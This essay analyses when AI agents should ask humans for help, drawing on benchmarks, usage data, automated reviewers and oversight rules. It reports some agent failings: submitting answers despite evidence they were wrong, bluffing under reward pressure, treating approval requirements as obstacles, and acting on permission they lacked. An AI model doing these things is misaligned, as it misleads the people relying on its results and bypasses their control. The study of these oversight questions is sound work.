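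Dang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), measured against the best fixed rule for when to defer. The proof assumes that one fixed rule, which may take the time into account, is as good as any at every step. It also assumes that the system's actions don't affect the experts' accuracy. A clerk who gets rusty because the agent seldom asks violates this second assumption, as in the proofs for learning algorithms with a mentor. Because the system explores less and less often, it also takes longer and longer to notice that a clerk has recovered. It would have to explore at a constant rate to keep that delay from growing.

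### When more questions make the answers worse

Too many questions can also reduce a person's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* models a person's workload as the number of cases the system has deferred to them. In one set of simulations with sessions of 200 images, the person's accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks after a warm-up of 5 to 20 cases, and has fallen halfway to a floor of 40–50% after 50 to 100 cases. The system therefore has to consider how asking now will affect later answers in the session. It may handle a moderately hard case itself so that the person is still fresh for a harder one.

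Developers also set lower and upper limits on the share of cases that go to the person. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside these limits. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the system learns to defer about 60% of cases. The lower limit works as a deferral floor, although it is meant to meet a target for dividing the work, not to preserve anyone's skill.

The method beat earlier ones on four sets of images, but the people were simulated, and their workload went back to zero before every session. Nothing carries over from one day to the next, so their skill can't fade. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people lose skill over time but never get tired. A clerk can get tired from too many questions in a day and still lose skill because there are too few over a year.

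Warm-up also matters when the floor is low, because a clerk who gets a single question in the middle of other work answers it before warming up. A shop that can hold refunds for a few hours might get better answers by giving the clerk the day's 20 random checks in one sitting.

### Practising on the hardest cases

The models of skill treat all practice the same, but a system that learns to defer sends people the cases where its confidence is lowest. Nobody knows whether these cases teach a clerk more or less than ordinary ones. They probably also tire the clerk faster, but the fatigue simulation counts every deferred case as the same amount of work.

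Hard cases also make it difficult to tell whether the clerk is getting worse. Suppose the clerk gets 98% of ordinary tickets right and 80% of hard ones, and one ticket in ten is hard. Before the agent arrives, the clerk is right 96% of the time. Once the agent sends only hard tickets, that falls to 80%, though the clerk hasn't lost any skill. A system that rates the clerk on recent results, without adjusting for difficulty, would lower its estimate of the clerk's reliability and ask less often. Mou and colleagues' simulations don't test for this, because the expert's accuracy in them depends on the time, not the difficulty of the case.

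The shop can avoid this mistake by judging the clerk on randomly chosen tickets. These have the same mix of easy and hard cases as the shop's whole workload, so a fall in the clerk's score on them is much better evidence of lost skill.

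## How often today's AI agents ask

In the theory, a designer chooses the query rate or an algorithm calculates it. For agents built on language models, the rate depends on the model's training, the agent's instructions and the user's settings. Some measurements come from tests that an agent can't pass without asking, and others from records of how people use coding agents.

### Tasks with facts missing

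*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used 300 tasks that leading models could already solve, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers created three to five gaps in the information for each task. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop had to be. Other tasks had ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. The agent could ask about any gap through a tool called ask_human. A second language model answered in place of a person. It gave the missing fact if the question was specifically about it, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

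Agents rarely notice these gaps before they start work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions with a measure called *Ask-F1*. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The score combines them:

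Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

With all the facts provided, the models solved 75–89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4–24%. The table shows the results for the database tasks, which had four gaps each on average.

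| Model | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Solved with all facts | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 19% | 87% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.7 | 23% | 38% | 29% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 60% | 47% | 53% | 89% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 91% | 38% |

The last column understates how well the models ask, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. A model that finds each of four gaps with a probability of 62% finds all four in about 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it finds all four at least once 38% of the time, the same rate Claude achieved.

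The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to whether it asks when it should. On the software tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average of 3.6 gaps per task. But only 28% of its questions were relevant, and it solved 12% of the tasks.

A shop wouldn't quite want to maximise Ask-F1 either, because an agent with a higher score can cost it more. Suppose two agents face a task with four gaps. One asks 20 questions, resolves every gap and scores 33%. The other asks two questions that resolve one gap each, leaves two gaps open and scores 67%. If each question takes €3 of the clerk's time and a wrong result costs €200, the first agent costs the shop €60 and the second €206. The test also can't measure how often agents ask when nothing is missing, because every task has gaps.

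### Three ways of failing to ask

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and found a different pattern for each family of models.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without detecting that anything was missing. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind.

Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice a problem and do nothing about it. When it had no way to ask, it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong in 45% of the database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With a tool for asking, the figure was 40%, so being able to ask made little difference. Each percentage is based on only 20 failures.

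Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many questions on database tasks, but they were often too broad to get useful answers. It got stuck less often when the tool was available, though many of the actions it then took were wrong.

A designer could help a model like Claude by making it ask whenever it concludes that it is stuck. This wouldn't help the GPT models, because they showed no doubt. Someone else has to find their errors, as with the refunds the agent was confident about.

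### Instructions and newer models

How often a model asks can depend heavily on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of tasks using GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code solved 3% using Claude Opus 4.7. The same two models had solved 29% and 27% in the benchmark's original harness, though the mix of tasks may have differed. Some of the products strongly discourage questions once the agent has started writing code.

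The researchers then told the agents that they had to ask questions and would fail if they didn't. Codex's rate of asking rose from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7 with no change in the model's knowledge, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12%. It responded better when the researchers removed its permission to skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer, but even with the best instructions they found, it solved only 15%.

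Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80% on the ranking for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% and Grok 4.7 scored 76%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% on the ranking but scored 24% in the original experiment. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks. Still, Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 4.6 on the same ranking.

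These scores appear to count the best of three attempts, as before, but a shop gets only one attempt at each ticket. If the attempts were independent, a score of 77% would imply a 39% success rate on a single attempt. The real rate is probably higher, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The reference models could solve almost none of these tasks without the missing facts, and each question can obtain only one of those facts. So a model that solves most of the tasks must ask several questions in each. In this test, more capable models ask more questions because they detect more of the missing facts.

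### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. New users turned these approvals off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The comparison includes only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start.

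Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work after one user message. Anthropic thinks people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

Approval prompts come from a rule in the product, but the agent decides when to ask a clarifying question. Claude Code asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, as a calibrated agent should. Anthropic warns that features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers, and that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. The low precision of Claude's questions on HiL-Bench's software tasks supports the second warning. In 35% of its stops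 the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting, so many of the stops weren't about missing facts.

Human involvement, by contrast, fell as tasks became more complex. Among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them.

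Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged how difficult each task was and whether it succeeded, and the researchers couldn't check much of the underlying data by hand because of privacy limits. Anthropic notes that code is easier to test than most other work, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere.

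Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, shows how much the agent does between the user's messages, though it doesn't count the agent's questions. Each message led to about ten actions on average, with about five when the user seemed to be a novice in the subject and twelve when the user seemed to be an expert. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. The experts probably gave more precise instructions, so they may have had less need to check in. But this means the agent did the most between messages when working for the people best able to spot a mistake.

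### When a second model approves the actions

Companies have since replaced most of these approvals with automated review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. Codex can act freely within a restricted part of the computer, called a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action that goes beyond it. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions go outside the sandbox, and each would previously have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds another way to proceed in four of those cases and asks the user in the other three. The share of actions that reach a person falls from 7.2% to 0.03%.

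Cursor, another coding product, uses a similar reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) reports that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked.

Anthropic made automated review the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026. In the earlier experiment where testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic reports that users were already starting a quarter of sessions with approval prompts bypassed, so for those users the alternative to automated review was often no review.

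In the same figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. When the agent asks to run a particular command, the user often has to judge something the agent understands better.

Automated review seems to stop dangerous commands better than a tired person does, but it gives people little evidence about its own errors. In OpenAI's illustration, the reviewer had rejected all three actions that reach the user, so the user learns nothing from them about the 713 it approved. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task. It also never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

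### Ability, training and settings

An agent may ask less because it has become more capable, because its training rewarded finishing the task, or because its users have turned approvals off. In the theory, an agent stops asking once it has learned what the mentor would do, so only greater capability justifies a falling rate.

Anthropic's internal figures come closest to showing this, since interventions fell while success rose. But the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, while the doubled success rate covers only the hardest tasks. Anthropic's employees may also have become better at giving instructions. And the study measured how often people stepped in, not how often the agent asked.

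Training can make an agent ask less often without making it more reliable. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, including handing the task to a person, guessing gets more reward on average than handing over, even with only a 5% chance of being right. If a wrong result instead deducts c, handing over is better whenever the chance of success is below c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 90% for c = 9. Training can also discourage questions in the middle of a task, because they only use up time if nobody answers them.

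Little direct evidence shows how much this affects agents in use. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) looks at when training with automatically checked rewards teaches a model to bluff. Trębacz and colleagues write that optimising an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, so they give the decision to a separate reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission they didn't have, but couldn't fully explain why.

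Training can also make a model ask more. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each task, they also added the fraction of gaps it had found to its score. Under this scheme, a question on a task with four gaps is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap.

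*HiL-Bench* (2026), a shorter account of the work by the same researchers, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them. Training on one kind of task helped somewhat with the other, so the model probably learned something general about when to ask. But each test used only 30 tasks, all of which were missing information the model needed. A model that just learned to ask more would also have improved its recall, and the tests don't show whether the trained model would stay quiet when it had everything it needed.

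When users switch approvals off, the rate of asking falls immediately, even though the model hasn't changed. Users may do this because the agent has a good record, but they may also be tired of approving requests or want to leave it running overnight. Random checks can show whether the lower rate is justified, which can't be determined by counting the agent's questions.

### Several agents, one person

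The rate may also fall because the person answering questions is busy. Suppose a clerk can answer 100 questions a day and each agent handles 1,000 tickets a day. A single agent could ask for help on up to 10% of its tickets, but ten agents sharing the clerk could average at most 1%, even if none of them had learned anything.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies how agents should share one person's attention. Each agent in the model lacks one fact. In every period, it can search the records for that fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total loss from delays, searches, interruptions and use of the person's time.

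Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain a fact, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but the chance for the next search falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point the agent should ask instead. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy.

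Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always optimal. For example, suppose the clerk answers one question an hour and has two tickets waiting. The urgent ticket costs €3 for every hour it stays open, and its agent has two hours of other work to do while the question waits. The minor ticket costs €1 an hour and needs only the clerk's answer. The clerk should answer the minor question first, because the urgent ticket takes two hours either way. The total cost is then €7, compared with €8 in the opposite order.

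Suppose there is a second urgent ticket just like the first. If the clerk still starts with the minor question, one urgent ticket waits until the third hour, and the total is €16. Answering both urgent questions first lowers the total to €15. The minor question therefore moves from first place to last, although that ticket hasn't changed.

Their own method works out how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other and uses those figures to plan for the whole group. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18–31% lower than with three common rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with language-model agents.

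In the model, the person's answers are always correct and the system has the correct probability that each search will succeed. The model also leaves out the value of the person's practice and of evidence about the agents' errors, so random checks would only add to the queue. Some companies already adjust how often their agents ask for help to the staff available. Wang and colleagues cite OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that the company can change when it is short of staff.

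### Asking a stronger model

An agent can avoid the queue by asking another model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can stop partway through an answer and hand the task to a larger one. At each step, the small model estimates the probability b that its finished answer would be correct. If the only alternative is to finish the answer itself, it should hand over when

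b < q − γ/L + rκ/L

Here q is the probability that the larger model is right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, r is the number of steps left and κ is the penalty for each step. The small model should therefore hand over more readily when the penalty for a mistake is large or many steps remain. In practice it can also continue for a while to check whether the answer is going well. Shaikh proves that the best policy then still uses a threshold on b, but the threshold changes from step to step.

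The main weakness is again confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a wrong refund costs €200, and the larger model errs on 3% of tickets and costs €0.10 to use. At the last step, the small model should hand over any ticket where its chance of being right is below about 97%. If it estimates 98% when the true chance is 70%, it keeps the ticket, and the shop loses about €54 more on average than it would if the larger model handled it. Shaikh's main result is an upper limit on the extra cost, and that limit depends on how well calibrated the small model's estimate is, so better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for handing over.

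Shaikh tested the idea on code, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. Handing over partway through an answer gave better results than waiting for a complete answer before deciding, with the same amount of compute. As the small model wrote, its estimate also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The theory assumes that the larger model is equally reliable whatever the small model's signals show. If tickets that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for the other, handing over helps less than the formula predicts.

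An agent can send all of its questions to a larger, stronger model instead of the clerk, even if that model is less accurate than the clerk. In the earlier example, a question to the clerk costs the shop €7 on average, which covers €3 of paid time and the clerk's errors on 2% of tickets. A question to the larger model costs €6.10 on the same basis, so an agent that minimises cost will never ask the clerk, however unsure it is. The agent still gets better decisions than it would make alone, and it can learn from the answers. But the clerk gets no practice, and nobody sees the errors that the two models have in common.

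## Setting a minimum rate of asking, and its costs

An agent that judges a question only by how much it helps with the current ticket may stop consulting the clerk altogether. If the shop wants the clerk to stay involved, it has to set a minimum rate of asking. The table compares six ways of doing this against the four benefits of asking.

| Kind of floor | Right action on the ticket | Training data | Evidence about the agent's errors | Practice for the clerk |
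|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks before payment | Only on tickets drawn | Yes | Best for common tickets | On typical tickets |
| Mandatory questions before irreversible actions | Yes, where a mistake is permanent | Only on those actions | Only on those actions | Only on those actions |
| A minimum for each kind of ticket | Only on tickets drawn | Includes rare kinds | Includes rare kinds | Includes rare kinds |
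| Permission that expires | During renewals | During renewals | During renewals | During renewals |
| Parallel review | Only by later correction | Yes | As good as random checks | Yes |
| Practice cases | No | Little | None | Yes |

Requiring an AI to ask before irreversible actions may add few interruptions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude classified the actions and counted an email to a customer as irreversible, so another definition could give a very different figure. Even at 0.8%, many long tasks could require a question. If irreversible actions occurred at random, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one.

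OpenAI has promised its users a minimum of this kind. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes the company's assurance that ChatGPT "requests permission before taking actions of consequence", and objects that this makes the user responsible for those actions. The objection is strongest when the user can't judge the action.

An overall rate can leave rare situations almost unchecked. If the shop gets one claim a day about a recalled product, a 1% random check reaches such a claim about once in 100 days. The shop could instead set a minimum number of checks for each kind of ticket. Five checks a month on each of 20 kinds comes to 100 checks, or 0.3% of 30,000 tickets. If the agent gets half of one kind wrong, five checks have a 97% chance of including an error. If it gets only a tenth wrong, the chance is 41%, and the shop would need 29 checks to reach 95%. The agent shouldn't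 sort the tickets itself, because mislabeling a ticket would also hide it from the right check.

With a permission that expires, the agent may decide a kind of ticket alone for, say, 90 days. It then has to hand the next 60 such tickets to the clerk and match the right answer on all of them. This is a slow way to find faults. If all 1,000 of the shop's daily tickets were of this kind and a fault made every decision wrong, the agent would get 45,000 tickets wrong on average before the next renewal. The same 60 checks, spread at random over the 90 days, would catch the fault after about 1,500. But expiry is safer if the checks stop, because every ticket goes to a person when nobody renews the permission. With random checks, the agent carries on unchecked if a manager cuts the budget for them.

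In *parallel review*, the agent acts immediately, and the clerk works through a copy of the ticket without seeing what the agent did. Someone then compares the two answers. This causes no delay, but a wrong payment has already gone out by the time anyone notices, so it suits decisions the shop can correct later.

### Pilots and baggage screeners

Airlines have long had minimum requirements for practice. Under US rules, an airline pilot may fly a type of aircraft only after making at least three take-offs and landings in it within the past 90 days, so the pilot's permission expires too. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots to fly departures and arrivals by hand and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings, a task that nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator had failed.

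The evidence that such rules work is indirect and comes mainly from the finding that short-haul pilots are better at flying by hand. Take-offs and landings mainly exercise aircraft handling, but the pilots in the simulator had more trouble with navigation. People can therefore meet a required minimum without practising the skill they are losing. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends a similar rule for office work, making institutions responsible for structured practice without the AI system.

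Airport baggage screening uses *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The machine records whether the screener flags it, then shows that the threat was false. EU rules count this towards screeners' compulsory refresher training if the image library holds at least 6,000 images and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on such a machine.

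People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In laboratory searches that the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. False threats counter this effect by making targets more common and giving screeners feedback that they hardly ever get from real threats. But false threats only measure how well screeners find the threats in the library, so screeners could still miss a new kind of bomb.

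The shop could plant errors in the same way. In the earlier model, a clerk who reviews proposals that the agent is confident about misses 74% of the errors, because fewer than 1% of the proposals are wrong. If the shop added 19 wrong proposals to every 190 real ones, about one in ten would be wrong. A clerk who adjusted to this mix would miss 36% of the errors, but would also object to about three more correct proposals in each batch. The payment system would have to remove the planted proposals before any money moved.

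### What the EU AI Act requires

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medicine, and probably not a refund agent. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text, requires these systems to be supplied in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, monitor them, detect anomalies and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

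Article 14 sets no general rate of asking. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so the system must in effect ask every time. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it deems the requirement disproportionate. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces a passage of the act's preamble that calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". An example would be a payment system that holds randomly chosen refunds and that the agent cannot override.

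The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to *AI Act*, a timeline the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, keep the act's core requirements. However, they weaken one duty that bears on skill. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

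Nobody has settled how to test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a clerk has a stop button and has attended a course. To find out whether the clerk would press the button at the right time, testers have to give the clerk wrong decisions and count how many the clerk misses, as airports do when they test security screeners with fake threats.

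### How large the minimum should be

A simple calculation shows what the size of a floor depends on. The figures are invented, so the results are only an illustration. Let λ be the probability that a fault begins at any given ticket, H the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a check and q the share of tickets that the clerk checks at random. A fault lasts until a check catches one of its errors, and by then the agent has made about 1/q errors. The average cost per ticket is therefore

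cq + λH/q

Asking more often costs more in checks but ends faults sooner. The total cost is lowest when a shop spends as much on checks as it loses to wrong decisions, which happens at a rate of q = √(λH/c). Suppose a fault begins once in 100,000 tickets (λ = 10⁻⁵), a wrong decision costs €100 (H) and a check costs €5 (c). The best rate is then 1.4%, or 14 tickets a day in a shop that handles 1,000. If a wrong decision costs €10,000, the best rate is 14%, so a shop should check decisions more often when mistakes cost more.

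As long as mistakes do some harm, the best rate of asking reaches zero only if the fault rate λ does. The best rate falls as the square root of λ, so faults have to become a hundred times rarer to justify asking a tenth as often. If λ falls as 1/t, the best rate falls as 1/√t.

After N tickets without a fault, the shop can be 95% sure only that λ is below about 3/N. With the same costs, a million such tickets justify an asking rate of about 0.8%, and 100 million justify 0.08%. These rates hold only if the future resembles the past, so the old record no longer applies if the shop installs a new model or rewrites its refund policy.

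The formula also assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong decision. Suppose instead that the clerk's chance of spotting an error falls in proportion to practice. In Huang and Vishnoi's model of skill, it settles at about q/k when q is small, where k is again the strength of forgetting relative to learning. A check then catches an error only q/k of the time, so the agent makes about k/q² errors before anyone notices. The cost per ticket becomes

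cq + λHk/q²

This is lowest when q is the cube root of 2λHk/c. With k = 2, that is about 9%, more than six times the earlier figure.

| Check rate | Total cost per ticket if the clerk spots every error | Total cost per ticket if skill depends on practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | €0.14 | €10 |
| 5% | €0.27 | €1.05 |
| 9% | €0.46 | €0.70 |
| 20% | €1.01 | €1.05 |

The table suggests that a shop that doesn't know how fast its clerk forgets should choose a rate on the high side. The shop loses about 30 cents a ticket if it checks 9% of tickets when 1.4% would have been enough, but more than €9 if it checks 1.4% when it needed 9%.

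This calculation treats the share of tickets that people check as the clerk's share of practice, which is right only if the shop keeps as many clerks as it had before the agent arrived. If a single clerk who can decide 100 tickets a day does all the checks, each check adds ten times as much to that clerk's share of practice, and the best rate falls to about 4%. Lowering k to 0.1 with the original number of clerks also reduces the best rate, to about 3.6%.

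Practice cases can also maintain the clerk's skill. But an old ticket takes the clerk as long as a live one and doesn't show whether the agent is making errors now. It makes sense to save practice cases for situations that rarely come up in live tickets, as airlines use simulators to train pilots for emergencies.

### When the person is less accurate than the agent

Besides taking the clerk's time, a check can replace a right decision with a wrong one. Suppose the agent errs on 0.5% of tickets and the clerk on 2%. If the clerk's answer overrides the agent's on 2% of tickets, errors per 10,000 tickets rise from 50 to 53, and at 9% they rise to about 64. Lange sets out the general form of this worry, the "track-record argument". If a source reliably outperforms you, you do best to adopt its answer, and mixing in your own reasons only makes you less accurate.

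Many experiments support this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse when the AI was better alone, but 0.46 better when the person was.

In one of the experiments, people were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. On a second task, classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

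Newer systems show the same pattern. In their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments might explain that.

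These results are a good reason not to have the clerk make the final decision after seeing the agent's proposal. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are weaker evidence against other kinds of floor, and they don't measure whether people stay able to supervise.

The experiments may also underrate people who have time to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Among results where the AI explained its advice, the person and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better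 of the two alone when there was no feedback, and 0.30 better when there was. The second estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and no study assigned feedback at random. Still, the pattern fits the shop, since a clerk who never finds out which refunds were wrong can't learn when to distrust the agent.

### Why confidence is not enough to combine two answers

Following whichever of the clerk and the agent is surer can produce less accurate decisions than following either one alone, even if both are calibrated. This follows from a theorem in Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, about fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more calibrated forecasters into a decision on a yes-or-no question. If such a rule is never less accurate than the worst forecaster in any situation, it must essentially always follow the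 same forecaster. The only real exception is when another forecaster is completely certain.

An invented example shows how two calibrated judges can do worse together. The clerk and the agent both look at 120 claims:

- On 90 claims, both are 90% sure that the claim is valid, and all 90 are valid.
- On ten, the agent is 90% sure and the clerk puts the chance at 40%. None are valid.
- On another ten, the clerk is 90% sure and the agent puts the chance at 40%. None are valid.
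- On the last ten, both put the chance at 40%, and eight are valid.

Each is calibrated and, working alone, gets 102 claims right. If the shop always follows the more confident of the two, it gets only 92 right, because the more confident one is wrong on all 20 claims where they disagree. Averaging their probabilities gives the same result.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so a rule of this kind may still work well in a particular shop. The theorem also assumes that nobody has studied how the two sets of answers relate to each other. A shop with records of both answers and the outcomes would learn to refuse claims when the answers differ and to pay when both are 40%. It would then get 118 of the 120 claims right. Peng and colleagues note that their result can be avoided by learning from such joint records, or when the two judgements are independent.

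### Answering in parallel

Parallel review produces these joint records without letting the clerk's mistakes affect the shop's decisions. If the clerk errs on 2% of tickets and the agent on 0.5%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 25 of 1,000 randomly chosen tickets. The clerk will be wrong on about 20 of those and the agent on about five. If a second person examines the 25 tickets closely, with the full history and the policy at hand, the shop can find nearly all of the agent's errors in the sample. So a clerk who errs four times as often as the agent can still be a good check on it, as long as the two rarely err on the same tickets.

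At a 2% rate, a shop with 1,000 tickets a day would have one disagreement to settle every two days and find an agent error about every ten days. The clerk would practise on whole decisions and get feedback from the disagreements. The agent's decision would stand unless a closer look overturned it, so the clerk's 20 errors would do no harm.

There is good evidence for collecting independent answers. Berger and colleagues say the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgements are well documented, unlike the gains from showing people the AI's advice. But nobody can guarantee that the judgements are independent. If the clerk and the agent both follow an outdated policy, they will agree on the wrong answer, and the review won't reveal the error. The clerk's answers also stop being independent if the clerk sees the agent's decision first.

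Parallel review doesn't protect irreversible decisions, where the shop needs the answer before it acts. For those, it could let the clerk overrule a more accurate agent only for specific reasons. Lange proposes four grounds for withholding deference to an AI system:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable source disagrees.
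- The person has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider, such as a customer's stay in hospital.

A general feeling that the agent is wrong wouldn't be enough. People can use the second ground only if somebody has been collecting evidence of errors, so the rule itself depends on a minimum rate of asking.

### Knowledge that changes nothing

A clerk can know something the agent doesn't without that knowledge changing the decision. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that a claim is valid, and the clerk's opinion would lower that to 80%. If wrongly paying costs the shop as much as wrongly refusing, the shop should pay either way, and asking the clerk wastes time. If a wrong payment costs nine times as much as a wrong refusal, the shop should pay only above 90%, so the clerk's opinion changes the decision from paying to refusing.

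In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) turn this into a general measure. They calculate, for each answer the person might give, how much the shop would lose by sticking with the agent's original choice. That loss is zero if the answer doesn't change the best action. They prove that the average of these losses is exactly the value of asking.

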